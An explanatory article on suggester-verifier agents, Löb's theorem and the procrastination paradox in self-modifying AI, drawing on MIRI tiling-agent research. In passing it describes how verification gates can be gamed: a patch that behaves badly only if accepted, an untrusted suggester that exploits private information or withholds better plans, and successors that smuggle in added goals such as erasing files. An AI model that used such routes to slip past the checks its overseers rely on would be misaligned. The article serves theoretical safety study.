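# Suggester-verifier agents and the procrastination paradox

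## Background: agents that must reason about the agents they build

A self-improving program can replace its own code, so people who rely on it need some assurance that the new version will still serve the old one's goal. The suggester-verifier agent is a theoretical design that uses proofs to provide this assurance. An untrusted search process proposes actions, including rewrites of the agent, and a simple checker allows only those with a valid proof justifying them. A problem arises when the agent must approve a successor, which is an agent it builds or becomes by rewriting itself. If it trusts its successor's proofs outright, it can prove at every step that its task may wait until the next step, and it never does the task. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. If it withholds that trust, it cannot approve even a harmless rewrite, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle after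 the logician Martin Löb.

A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs software, and the software it can edit may include its own. When such an agent drafts a patch to the part of itself that plans its work, many current systems use an automated gate to decide whether to accept the patch. The gate may be a test suite, an automated reviewer, or a reward model (a second model that scores outputs). Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that such a gate has to stop and give an answer, while its users care about how the patched agent will behave over an unlimited run of situations. The paper proves that no gate can accept all real improvements and reject everything else. The proof constructs a patch that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. Tests of limited length restore a guarantee,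 but only for the test score, and the paper constructs a chain of patches in which every step raises that score and lowers the true one.

The theorem rules out a gate that accepts every good patch and rejects every bad one. A gate that requires proofs will reject some good patches because it finds no proof that they are good, but it will never accept a bad one, provided that everything it can prove is true. This assumption seems harmless when the patch changes, for example, a sorting routine, but much less so when the patch creates another agent that also acts on proofs.

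### Agents outside and inside their world

This problem does not arise in much of the theory of ideal agents, because those agents stand outside the world they act on. The best-known example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a perfect learner. AIXI repeatedly sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI cannot exist in any of the worlds it considers, because those worlds are all computable and AIXI is not. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare such an agent to a man, Alexei, playing a video game. He presses buttons and sees pixels, but nothing in the game can reach his brain. Their contrasting character, Emmy, lives inside the game. She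 is smaller than her world, is made of the same material, and can alter herself.

A formal model of an agent in Emmy's position came from Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. They moved the agent into its environment in two steps. First they put its code and memory there, where other things can read and change them. AIXI cannot predict, even in principle, that its engineers will one day give it new sensors or faster code; an agent of this kind can. Then they let the environment do the agent's computing too, so that agent and world no longer take turns as separate machines. What remains is a sequence of states of the agent, and a law ρ that gives the probability of each next state π from the history h of earlier ones. The value of a history is

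V(h) = Σ ρ(π | h) · [γₜ · u(hπ) + V(hπ)],

where the sum runs over the possible next states, hπ is the history with π added, u scores that longer history, and γₜ is a discount that keeps the total finite. The best agent is the starting program, of at most some fixed length, that has the highest value.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to their neighbours. The agent is a square patch of cells, and it scores 1 at every step while one pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Small moving patterns may drift in from outside and destroy the heart, so a good patch must avoid them. After the first step, nothing in the grid marks the boundary between the patch and the rest of the world. Whoever lays out the first cells makes the only free choice in the set-up.

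An agent that redesigns itself must repeatedly choose what its successor will be. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, a 2014 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, Fallenstein and Soares observe that AIXI assumes its future versions will keep maximising expected reward. An embedded agent cannot assume this. Its future self is part of the environment, and the agent must find reasons to think that this part will behave well. This lets the agent evaluate a switch to an entirely different architecture with the same tools it uses to evaluate a small patch. But leaving its code alone also becomes an action, one that produces an identical successor the agent must still have grounds to trust.

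### Expecting a win without foreseeing the moves

What grounds could it have? The obvious method is to work out what the successor would do in each situation and check that it is good. This fails as soon as the successor is the better thinker. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the usual example. Anyone who could tell where Deep Blue would move, Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. To build a machine that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up knowing its moves in advance. (The machine had a further source of surprise. One of its designers, Hsu, remarks in Scientific American's *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* that the same program on the same hardware might behave differently when restarted from the same position, because of its parallel search.)

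Deep Blue's programmers did know how it searched through possible continuations and ranked the resulting positions. According to Yudkowsky in *Vingean reflection*, this knowledge gave them a justified but abstract belief that the machine was "trying to win". They could predict the result of the game better than the next move.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, that if a parent agent could check what its successor would do in all scenarios, it would already know the successor's actions, and the successor would not be any smarter. An agent must therefore reason about a smarter successor without knowing the particular actions it will take. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Vingean principle in 2013, after Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict agents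 cleverer than themselves. The principle concerns reasoners with limited time, since a patient clerk with enough paper could run Deep Blue's program by hand and predict every move. This method would hardly help the parent, which would have to do all of its successor's thinking before deciding whether to build it.

Suppose, then, that the successor may make any of ten observations and respond with any of a hundred actions. A parent that could foresee the responses would check ten pairs of observation and action. A parent that cannot foresee them needs one statement that covers whatever the successor picks:

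for every observation o and every action a, if the successor would take a on seeing o, then a serves the goal.

In this line of work, the successor's observations, inner states and actions may appear only inside quantifiers, such as "for every". The parent can't prove a statement about every action by checking actions one at a time, so it has to argue from the rule by which the successor chooses. If that rule is to act only on proofs, the parent knows that any action the successor takes on its search process's advice will come with a proof that the action is good. The parent still has to get from "there is a proof that a is good" to "a is good", and the logical difficulty lies in this step, even though it looks like a formality.

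### Why proofs

Most of the research on this problem came from MIRI between 2012 and 2015, mainly from Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Soares. None of them proposed building proof-based agents. Fallenstein and Soares say that an agent that reasons about its environment through formal logic is not realistic. In the abstract of their later survey (in MIRI's *New report*, 2015), they call it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs. They used proofs because the standard model of a rational agent, which maximises expected utility, does not satisfy the Vingean principle, and formal proof was the best available model of reasoning abstractly about an agent.

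They also had two reasons to hope that the lessons would carry over. First, formal logic suits source code much better than it suits the physical world, and people already use it where failure has very serious consequences, as with autopilot software. Second, the same difficulties seemed likely to return in agents that do not use proofs. Paul Christiano and others had built a system based on probabilities to try to avoid the Löbian obstacle, and it turned out to have the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. That was only one example, and the system was closely related to the proof-based ones, so in 2014 the second claim was still largely speculative.

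The agenda explains the purpose of its formal models by comparing them to work on chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, because no move follows of necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible continuations. Nobody could run that search in full, but it defined what practical chess programs were approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted their models to do the same for reasoning about successors.

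### Theories, proofs and truth

A theory, in the logician's sense, is a set of axioms together with rules of proof. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), which has axioms for zero, adding one, addition and multiplication, along with the principle of induction. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is far stronger and can express nearly all of mathematics. A proof is a finite list of statements in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. PA proves 2 + 2 = 4 in a few lines, and it proves by induction that a + b = b + a for all numbers a and b. A short program can check a proof line by line, even though the proof may have been very hard to find.

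A proof is a string of symbols, so one can encode it as a number, much as a computer stores a text file. PA can then express statements about proofs as statements about numbers. For any statement φ, the formula □φ means "some number encodes a proof of φ". The box always refers to a particular theory, here PA. The formula □φ is a different claim from φ itself. For example, if φ is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, then □φ means that a string of symbols proving the conjecture in PA exists. The conjecture could be true without having such a proof.

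A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1. It is sound if everything it proves is true of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A sound theory is always consistent, because 0 = 1 is false. The reverse does not hold, and a theorem of Kurt Gödel supplies a neat example. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ". The consistency of T is then the statement ¬□(0 = 1), "no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1", with the box referring to T. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns theories that contain basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list:

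if T is consistent, then T does not prove ¬□(0 = 1).

Let U be PA with the added axiom □(0 = 1), which means "PA is inconsistent". If U were inconsistent, PA could refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out as long as PA is consistent. So U is consistent, but it is unsound because the added axiom is false.

A false theory can avoid contradicting itself because its axioms can all hold in some structure, called a model of the theory. Another theorem of Gödel's guarantees that every consistent theory has a model. In any model of U, some element must serve as a number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1. No ordinary number encodes such a proof, so the model must contain extra elements that lie beyond all the ordinary numbers, while still satisfying every axiom of PA. Logicians call such a model nonstandard. The "proof" inside it has more symbols than any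 ordinary number can count, so nobody could write it out.

The difference matters to an agent because a consistent theory can still prove false claims that something will eventually happen. Suppose a program checks 0, 1, 2 and so on in turn, and stops if it finds a number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. U proves that the program will stop. It never will, but no observation can refute U, because even after a trillion steps the program might still be about to stop. An agent that reasoned in U could accept a plan that achieves its goal only when the program stops, and wait forever.

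So an agent needs a sound theory, and a parent needs to know that its successor's theory is sound. The natural way to express such trust is to accept □φ → φ for every statement φ: if there is a proof of it, it is true. Someone who trusts PA will grant this for Goldbach's conjecture without any idea whether the conjecture holds. PA itself is much less free to do so. Löb proved in 1955 that, with □ referring to T,

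if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Demski and Garrabrant state the whole theorem in symbols as □(□φ → φ) → □φ. For 2 + 2 = 4 the theorem adds nothing, because PA proves the equation anyway. For Goldbach's conjecture, PA can prove "if PA proves the conjecture, then the conjecture is true" only if PA proves the conjecture itself. When φ is 0 = 1, □φ → φ is equivalent to ¬□(0 = 1), the statement of consistency. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a theory of this kind that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1.

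Soares and Fallenstein would like an agent to be able to infer that its successor's reasoning is sound, because the successor reasons much as the agent does and the agent's own reasoning is sound. But if the agent's theory included the premise that its own reasoning is sound, in the form □φ → φ for every φ, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every φ, including the false ones.

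## How a suggester-verifier agent chooses an action

An agent that makes a single choice and builds no successor does not face the difficulty with □φ → φ. For this case, Fallenstein and Soares give a short algorithm and a short proof that it is safe.

The model simplifies Orseau and Ring's. Instead of having a long history of states, the agent makes one observation o from a finite set O and takes one action a from a finite set A. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation. With ten observations and a hundred actions, there are 100¹⁰ policies, so it is impractical to find a good one by checking them all. An action includes both what the agent does to the outside world, such as moving a robot's arm, and the state in which it leaves its own code and memory, so the model needs no separate mechanism for self-modification.

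### Expected utility and the fallback

To compare actions, the agent needs a measure of how good they are. EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o, a number between 0 and 1. Nearly everything the agent assumes about its environment goes into this one function. Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, writes it out as

EU(o, a) = E[U | O = o, do(A := a)].

U is a score for how the world turns out, E is an average weighted by probability, and the bar means "given that". The "do" symbol comes from the study of causation. Soares treats the agent as one point in a causal graph, which is a network of variables with arrows running from causes to effects. Arrows lead into the agent from what it observes and out of it to what it influences. The expression do(A := a) means setting the agent's action to a directly, without changing any of its causes.

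Choosing an action a is different from learning that the agent did a. Suppose a thermostat turns on the heating whenever the weather is cold. Someone who finds the heating on can infer that it is cold outside, but someone who turns it on himself learns nothing about the weather, though he can still predict that the room will get warmer. An agent considering an action is like the person who turns on the heating, so its expected utility should count the action's effects and ignore what the action would have revealed to an observer.

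The agent also has a fallback policy, fb, which gives a default action fb(o) for every observation o. People have to be able to write this policy down and run it, so they can't expect it to perform especially well. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing", which won't solve the most pressing problems but is unlikely to destroy the world.

### The algorithm

The suggester, σ, is a program that people expect to be clever but do not fully trust. The agent accepts proofs in a theory T, such as ZFC. The agent chooses an action as follows.

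1. The agent makes an observation o and passes it to the suggester.
2. The suggester returns either an error or an action a, together with a piece of text that is supposed to be a proof in T of the statement EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)).
3. The verifier checks that the text is a valid proof in T and that its last line is exactly that statement.
4. If the text passes, the agent does a. If the text fails, or if the suggester returned an error, the agent does fb(o).

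The statement in the second step is the target theorem. Fallenstein and Soares take the term from Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose self-rewriting programs have a similar design. It means that a is at least as good as the default, given what the agent has seen. Soares calls such agents "meliorizing" because they try to improve on a fallback. In prose, he describes the theorem as showing that a has more expected utility, but his formula also has ≥, so a tie is enough.

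The target theorem must name the particular observation and action. Logicians write the number 2 inside arithmetic as S(S(0)), "the number after the number after 0", and the agent's observations and actions have names of the same kind. If the suggester proposes action 17, the last line of the proof must contain the name of 17. A valid proof of any other theorem, such as one stating that action 16 beats the default, does not license action 17. The verifier can check all of this by comparing symbols, without interpreting the proposal or separately evaluating action 17.

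### Why nobody has to compute EU

The suggester and the fallback policy must be programs that run. For EU, Fallenstein and Soares assume only that the agent has a definition in the language of set theory. They do not assume that anything ever calculates EU(o, a) for a particular observation o and action a.

This may look like a cheat, since the whole method rests on comparing two values of EU. But one can often prove that one quantity is at least as large as another without knowing either. Let x be 1 if the decimal digit of π in place 10¹⁰⁰ is even, and 0 if it is odd. Suppose the environment is such that

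EU(o, a) = (1 + x)/2 and EU(o, fb(o)) = x/2.

No computer is likely to find that digit by working through the expansion of π, so the two values can't be computed in practice. But their difference is ½ regardless of x, and the proof of the target theorem takes only a line or two. An agent that had to compute both sides first would never act.

In a realistic case, x would stand for something more complicated, such as an average over an enormous number of ways the world might be. The agent could not check them all, but a clever suggester might prove with a general argument that the proposed action does at least as well as the default in each one. A definition may even mention quantities that no program could compute. Because definitions can be this general, some true comparisons will have no proof in T, or none that the suggester can find, and the agent then falls back on its default.

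### The guarantee

Write sv(o) for the action that the whole agent ends up taking after observing o. The claim is that if T is sound, then for every observation o,

EU(o, sv(o)) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)).

The agent's action sv(o) satisfies EU(o, sv(o)) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)). If the suggester returned an error or text that failed the check, sv(o) is the fallback action fb(o), so the two sides are equal. Otherwise, sv(o) is an action a for which the verifier has accepted a valid proof in T that EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fb(o)). Because T is sound, this inequality is true.

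The argument makes no assumption about the suggester. A suggester that produces gibberish leaves the agent with its fallback policy, as does one that always returns an error. A malicious suggester can choose among the actions that have valid proofs, and may well choose the least useful, but each of them is at least as good as the default. Since the inequality holds for each observation separately, it also holds on average: if P(o) is the probability of observing o, then

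Σ P(o) · EU(o, sv(o)) ≥ Σ P(o) · EU(o, fb(o)).

This guarantee concerns expected utility (EU), so an action that is better on average can still turn out badly. It also depends on the chosen definition of EU, and a bad definition is one of several problems that a proof cannot protect against.

Fallenstein and Soares relate the result to a standard proposed by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wanted a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The verifier and a harmless fallback meet the requirement that the system not be destructive. Whether it is beneficial depends on the suggester, and no theorem covers this. People choose a suggester they have reason to hope will find something better than the fallback.

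### Where soundness comes in

The proof used the soundness of T once, to infer "a is at least as good as the default" from "T proves that a is at least as good as the default". Without soundness this step fails, and how badly it fails depends on how T is unsound.

An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including every target theorem. If the verifier's theory were inconsistent, the verifier would still check every line of a proof correctly, but it would accept any action for which the suggester supplied a proof.

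Consistency alone is not enough either. The theory U from the previous section is consistent, yet it proves that a certain program will stop when it never will. Suppose an agent's fallback is to do a job at once, rather badly, for a utility of ½. The suggester proposes leaving the job to a machine that will do it perfectly as soon as the program stops. This proposal is worth 1 if the program stops and 0 if it never does. U validly proves that the proposal is worth 1, which is at least ½, so an agent that checks proofs in U will accept it. The job then never gets done, because the program never stops.

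The guarantee needs less than full soundness. With ten observations and a hundred actions, there are only a thousand possible target theorems, and T only has to avoid proving the false ones. The guarantee would still hold if T proved false statements about prime numbers or infinite sets. But it's hard to see how anyone could be confident about those thousand statements in particular without comparing all the actions directly. The usual reason to trust T is that its axioms are true and its rules derive only truths from truths, which is a reason to trust all its theorems.

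The person arguing that the agent is safe holds this belief, but the agent need not. None of the four steps refers to soundness, and the verifier would run the same way if T were unsound. Fallenstein and Soares give their argument in ordinary mathematical prose, outside T, and a reader who believes the theorems of ZFC can follow it and agree. An agent deciding whether to build a successor of the same design would have to make the argument inside T, which is much harder.

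### An earlier rule: reach the goal or change nothing

The design has an earlier form, without expected utilities, in a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. There the agent has a goal G, which its action either achieves or does not. There is also a default state, written ∅, in which nothing of importance has changed. The suggester, Σ, proposes actions with proofs, and the verifier, Δ, follows this rule:

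do the action b only if T proves "if the agent does b, then G or ∅".

Doing nothing must lead to ∅. Then, by the same two cases as before, if T is sound, the agent either achieves its goal or leaves things as they were.

As an illustration, take an agent that controls two registers, which are storage cells that each hold a number. Both start at 0. The goal is that the two numbers add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Reaching the goal pays $20, leaving the registers at 0 pays $0, and any other result costs $1,000. (The two numbers must solve x² − 8x + 12 = 0, so they can only be 2 and 6, in either order.)

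Suppose Σ proposes writing 2 and 6. Its proof first uses the description of the registers to show that they will hold 2 and 6 after the action. It then shows that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, and concludes "G or ∅". Δ accepts the proof, so the agent writes the numbers and earns $20.

Next, Σ proposes 3 and 5, which add up to 8 but have a product of 15. The registers would hold neither a solution nor their original zeros, so the result would be neither G nor ∅, and a sound theory contains no proof of the required statement. Σ might send a valid proof that 3 + 5 = 8, which the verifier rejects because the last line is the wrong statement, or a thousand-page proof with an error, which it rejects because a line fails the check. Either way, the registers stay at 0 and the payoff is $0 instead of −$1,000.

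In a third proposal, the numbers are 6 and 2, which would work, but the proof is faulty. It shows that 6 × 2 = 12, then derives the sum by claiming that the sum of two numbers is always 4 less than their product. That is true of 6 and 2 but false in general (for example, for 1 and 1). No rule of T allows this step, so Δ blocks an action that would have earned $20. Δ checks only the proof, so it can't detect that a badly argued proposal is right. Σ can try again with a better proof.

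The verifier lets the agent profit from a suggester that is usually wrong, as long as some of its guesses come with valid proofs. Without a verifier, the agent would write whatever Σ proposes. If Σ were right 97 times in 100, each attempt would earn 0.97 × $20 − 0.03 × $1,000 on average, a loss of $10.60. Σ would have to be right more than 98 per cent of the time for the agent to break even. With the verifier, the agent never loses money, and it earns an average of 20 cents per attempt even if Σ produces a correct answer and a valid proof only once in a hundred attempts.

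### How the two rules differ

The two rules give the same results for these proposals. To apply the later rule, we treat leaving the registers alone as the default and convert each payoff of x dollars into a utility of (x + 1,000)/1,020, which lies between 0 and 1. The loss then has utility 0, the default about 0.98, and the goal 1. Writing 2 and 6 has a higher utility than the default, and writing 3 and 5 has a far lower one.

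The two rules can give different answers when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the registers are unreliable, and one attempt in a hundred to write 2 and 6 leaves some other pair of numbers there. The attempt is now worth 0.99 × $20 − 0.01 × $1,000, or $9.80 on average. This is better than nothing, so the rule based on expected utility allows it, given a proof. The rule "G or ∅" forbids it, because nobody can prove that the result will be G or ∅ when it might be neither. If the write fails one time in forty, the average drops to a loss of $5.50 and both rules forbid it. Hardly any action in the physical world has a certain outcome, which is a good reason to prefer the expected-utility rule outside of toy examples.

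The later rule also lets the designer choose the standard an action has to meet. An acceptable action has to do at least as well as the fallback policy, and the designer may pick a fallback that already achieves a good deal. Under "G or ∅", by contrast, the default state is always acceptable.

### An untrusted human as the suggester

The design requires so little of Σ that an untrusted human expert could take its place. The expert would think of numbers for the registers, write out a proof, and give the text to Δ.

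The agent's builders can argue that it is safe by reasoning about the text the expert sends. They don't need to prove that he is honest, which would be infeasible because it would require a mathematical theory of his brain and upbringing. For any string of symbols, either it contains an action with a valid proof of "G or ∅", or Δ does nothing. This covers everything the expert could send, so his ability and motives don't matter, even if he hopes to see the agent lose $1,000.

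The argument assumes that the expert can affect the world only by passing text to Δ. If he can type numbers into the registers himself or change Δ's code, a statement about strings no longer covers everything he can do. Under this assumption, the builders have to prove things only about Δ, a short program that compares lines of symbols.

The same argument applies if a computer program takes the expert's place, even if the program is far too complicated for its builders to analyse and far better than they are at finding proofs. The design meets the Vingean principle because any difference in intelligence between two such agents lies in their suggesters, and the argument for their safety doesn't depend on how the suggester works.

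### The rule permits doing nothing

If the builders assume nothing about Σ, they can't assume that it will ever help, since the human expert might refuse to write anything. So they can prove at most that the agent will either reach the goal or leave the default state in place. A parent agent that knows nothing about its successor's Σ is in the same position, and can hope to prove "G or ∅" but not G. The rule therefore has to include ∅. If it allowed only actions that provably lead to G, the parent could not build any successor whose suggester might fail to produce a suggestion.

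However, an agent can satisfy the rule forever without achieving anything. For example, it could leave the registers at 0 and build a second agent, which does the same, and so on without end. The registers keep their original zeros, so the state is always ∅, and "G or ∅" is true of every action in the sequence. The payoff is $0, although the first agent could have earned $20 by writing 2 and 6.

None of these agents has to reason badly. They follow the rule, but it requires too little of them. The first agent could even give its successor a program that only copies itself and never writes to the registers. From the program's text, it could correctly prove that the registers will stay at 0 without relying on the successor's proofs, and no false statement would appear anywhere.

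Expected utility with an idle fallback has the same gap, since doing nothing is exactly as good as the fallback. A better fallback prevents this. If the fallback policy is to write 2 and 6, then an agent that wants to leave the registers at 0 forever must first prove that $0 is at least as much as $20, which a sound theory cannot prove. An agent with such a fallback can put off its goal forever only if its theory proves something false, as happens in the procrastination paradox.

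## What the proof requirement does not protect

When a verifier with a sound theory accepts a suggestion, it guarantees only that the target theorem is true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) describe several cases in which every proof is valid but the agent still does badly. Some of these cases involve successors, and for those it helps to assume that the parent can already trust its successor's proofs, although justifying that trust is itself a hard problem.

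### Added goals

An agent with the goal G may build a successor whose verifier requires more than G. Suppose the successor acts only on a proof that its action leads to "(G and B) or ∅", where B is some further condition. Whenever G and B both hold, G holds, so everything this successor does leads to "G or ∅", and the parent can approve it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff point out that B can be anything.

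The agent with two registers earns $20 for writing two numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12 (goal G). Suppose its suggester finds a valid proof for writing 2 and 6 in 30% of attempts, a valid proof for writing 6 and 2 in 10%, and nothing usable in the rest. The agent then earns an average of $8 per attempt. It builds a successor with an equally good suggester but an added goal B, that the first register hold the larger number. The successor can no longer write 2 and 6, so its average falls to $2, yet the parent's guarantee is still true of it. The guarantee would also be true of a successor whose B was "the first register holds an odd number", even though G and B could never hold together and that successor would leave the registers at 0 forever.

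An added goal can also do harm outside the registers. The rule "G or ∅" protects the rest of the world only when the agent misses its goal. An action that writes 2 and 6 and also erases every other file on the machine leads to G, so it passes. The original agent would erase the files only if its suggester happened to propose such an action. A successor whose added goal B is "the other files are gone" would refuse to write 2 and 6 without also erasing those files.

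Hard-wiring the goal, by forbidding any successor whose verifier tests for something other than G, may not help much. Even if the verifier tests for G alone, a suggester that only proposes 6 and 2 has the same effect as adding the goal of putting the larger number first. What an agent pursues depends on both what its suggester proposes and what its verifier blocks, and the suggester is unrestricted by design.

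A ban on certain changes to the agent also leaves it free to change everything else. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents to treat their own code as one more part of the world, partly because an agent that may not alter itself in some way could build an outside device to make that change. The register agent could leave its verifier unchanged and install a relay that passes a pair of numbers to the registers only if the larger comes first. Installing the relay leaves the registers at 0, so "G or ∅" permits it. To exclude the relay, the builders would need a better statement than "G or ∅", one about the effects of actions.

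The weak statement lets the added goal in. It would be better to require a proof about expected utility, provided that the utility function counts lost files and missed payoffs. If the fallback is to do nothing, the agent could still approve the successor that earns $2. If the fallback is to carry on unchanged, the agent would need a proof that the successor earns at least $8, and a sound theory has no such proof. But both figures rest on assumptions about the suggester. The architecture makes this stronger statement hard to prove, because an agent that assumes nothing about suggesters can't calculate either figure. It would have the same trouble approving a successor that really was better.

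### A suggester that can see the coin

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's next example is a bet that pays $50 if a fair coin lands heads and $10 if it lands tails. The agent accepts any action with an expected payoff of at least $20. (The paper gives the expected payoff as $25, but its stated payoffs give ½ × $50 + ½ × $10 = $30. Both figures meet the $20 threshold.) The suggester has seen how the coin landed, but the verifier hasn't. If the coin landed heads, the suggester proposes nothing. If it landed tails, the suggester proposes the bet, with a correct proof that the expected payoff is $30.

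The agent therefore collects $10 every time it bets, and never $50. Suppose the $20 threshold is the price of a ticket for the bet. An agent that always bet would gain an average of $10 per bet, while this one loses $10 on every bet.

The proof contains no error, but it ignores a piece of evidence, namely that the suggester made the proposal. Suppose the suggester proposes the bet with probability h when the coin shows heads and t when it shows tails. Given a proposal, the probability of heads is h/(h + t), so

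expected payoff given a proposal = $10 + $40 · h/(h + t).

If h and t are equal, this is $30. It drops below $20 once t is more than three times h, and it is $10 when h is zero. The verifier could instead require a proof about this quantity, but that proof would need facts about h and t, which describe the suggester's behaviour. The design was attractive because its builders could argue for its safety without knowing any such facts.

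The rule "G or ∅" does not have this problem because logical proof is monotonic. Adding an axiom to a theory leaves every existing proof valid, so it never removes a theorem. If a sound theory proves that writing 2 and 6 leads to G, no fact the suggester knows can make this false. At worst, the suggester withholds a useful proof and the agent does nothing. Expected values, however, can change with new information. The bet is worth $30 to someone who knows only that the coin is fair, and $10 to someone who has seen it land on tails. The calculation that gave $30 is still correct after the coin lands, but it is no longer a good reason to bet.

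This shows a limit of the guarantee that Fallenstein and Soares proved for their expected-utility rule. In their model, the suggester receives only the agent's observation o, so it has no private information about the coin. If the suggester has its own sensor, the agent can end up worse off than under its fallback. The untrusted human expert, who was harmless under "G or ∅", is dangerous here if he can see the coin.

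Extra thinking time could do the same damage as an extra sensor. Suppose the bet depends on whether a far-off digit of π is even, and the agent's expected utility treats the digit as a fair coin because the agent hasn't computed it. A suggester that has computed it can choose to propose only bets the agent will lose. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses a similar difficulty. A standard argument for the laws of probability is that a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from anyone who breaks them. The argument assumes that the bookmaker knows exactly as much as the bettor. A better-informed bookmaker can win even against someone who obeys the laws, so it is doubtful whether one should take his bets at all. Demski and colleagues add that this assumption becomes unclear when reasoners have limited computing power, because some conclusions are only harder to reach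 than others. The builders of a suggester-verifier agent want a suggester that reaches conclusions the verifier could not, so they should expect the suggester to be better informed.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's repair makes the agent observe the value of every probabilistic variable before it chooses an action, so the suggester cannot hide any of these values. If the coin shows tails, the agent knows this and the bet is worth $10, so the proposal fails. A parent can trust a successor if it knows that the successor follows this requirement.

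They thought little of the repair themselves. Their formalism gives a probabilistic variable no value until the observation arrives, so the agent can't start with an estimate and revise it, although ordinary reasoning with probabilities consists largely of such revisions. If the agent first assumed ν = 0.7 and then observed ν = 1, it could prove 0.7 = 1, and from that contradiction it could prove anything.

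The architecture is at fault because the suggester chooses what to propose using information that the verifier doesn't have. An agent without this division would have seen tails and declined the bet.

### Maximising, satisficing and meliorizing

The agent with the coin compares each action with a fixed threshold, while Fallenstein and Soares's agent compares it with a fallback. A verifier can check proofs for either rule, or for others, because the rules differ only in what the suggester must prove.

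The most demanding rule is to maximise. The suggester must prove

EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, a′) for every available action a′.

Requiring a proof that an action is the best available prevents the suggester from proposing a poor action when a better one exists. With a hundred actions, the proof has to cover 99 comparisons. But if the actions include every program the agent could write into its own memory, the proof must show that none of those programs would do better. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered perfect maximisation impossible in all but trivial cases.

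An agent could treat unfinished calculations the way a poker player treats cards he can't see, and choose the action with the highest expected value given what it knows. It would then have no proof that its action was really the best. Demski and colleagues study agents of this kind. They prove that, under strong assumptions, an expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers an action that rewrites itself, so it would have no reason to take on an added goal that has drawbacks. Each rewrite may change the agent's response to only one observation, and the agent must judge the value of its future choice as well as if it already knew what the choice would be. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

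Satisficing requires much less. The suggester proves only that EU(o, a) is at least some threshold c. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's example, the threshold is 2 × 10¹⁵ units of utility, and the agent has found an action certain to yield 10¹⁶. It may nevertheless choose a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of taking that action, a 60 per cent chance of doing nothing, and a 10 per cent chance of destroying 10¹⁶ units. The lottery's expected utility is

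0.3 × 10¹⁶ + 0.6 × 0 − 0.1 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹⁵,

which just reaches the threshold. The agent has thrown away four-fifths of the value it could have had for certain, and its proof is valid. A threshold of 10¹⁶ would exclude the lottery, but to set it there the builders would need to know in advance how much the agent could achieve. If they set it too high, the agent never acts.

A meliorizing agent starts with a default plan and switches whenever the suggester finds a better one. It rejects the lottery if its current plan is already worth 10¹⁶, but accepts it if its plan is still to do nothing, because the lottery is worth more than zero.

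Yudkowsky and Herreshoff show the weakness of this rule with an example in which an asteroid threatens all 7 billion people on Earth. The agent's default is to do nothing, and the first suggestion it receives is to save 1,000 people immediately and then shut down. The agent does this because saving 1,000 people is better than saving none. Once it has shut down, it can't consider a plan that would have saved everyone.

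A satisficer with a threshold of a billion lives would have rejected this suggestion, as would a meliorizer whose default plan already saved a billion people. The failure in the asteroid case therefore comes mainly from the statement to be proved, which sets too low a standard. The architecture makes it worse, because the agent acts on the first proof that passes, and the untrusted suggester determines which proof comes first. The builders could make the agent collect suggestions until a deadline and then choose among them. This would help if the suggester just happened to find the small rescue first, but a hostile suggester could withhold the better plan.

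Meliorizing still looks like the most usable of these rules. Maximizing requires proofs that nobody can expect to find, and a satisficer can waste nearly all the value above its threshold. Even so, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff ended their paper by saying that nobody yet understood, even in outline, how a rational agent that reasons with probabilities should pursue its goals.

### Proving the wrong statement

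All of these rules take the definition of utility as given. If the definition leaves out something people care about, a valid proof can justify an action they would hate. Programmers who use proof checkers face the same problem on a smaller scale. A specification is a formal statement of what a program must do, and a checker can confirm that the program meets it. Engineers must check separately that the specification matches what people wanted, which they call validation.

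*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input.

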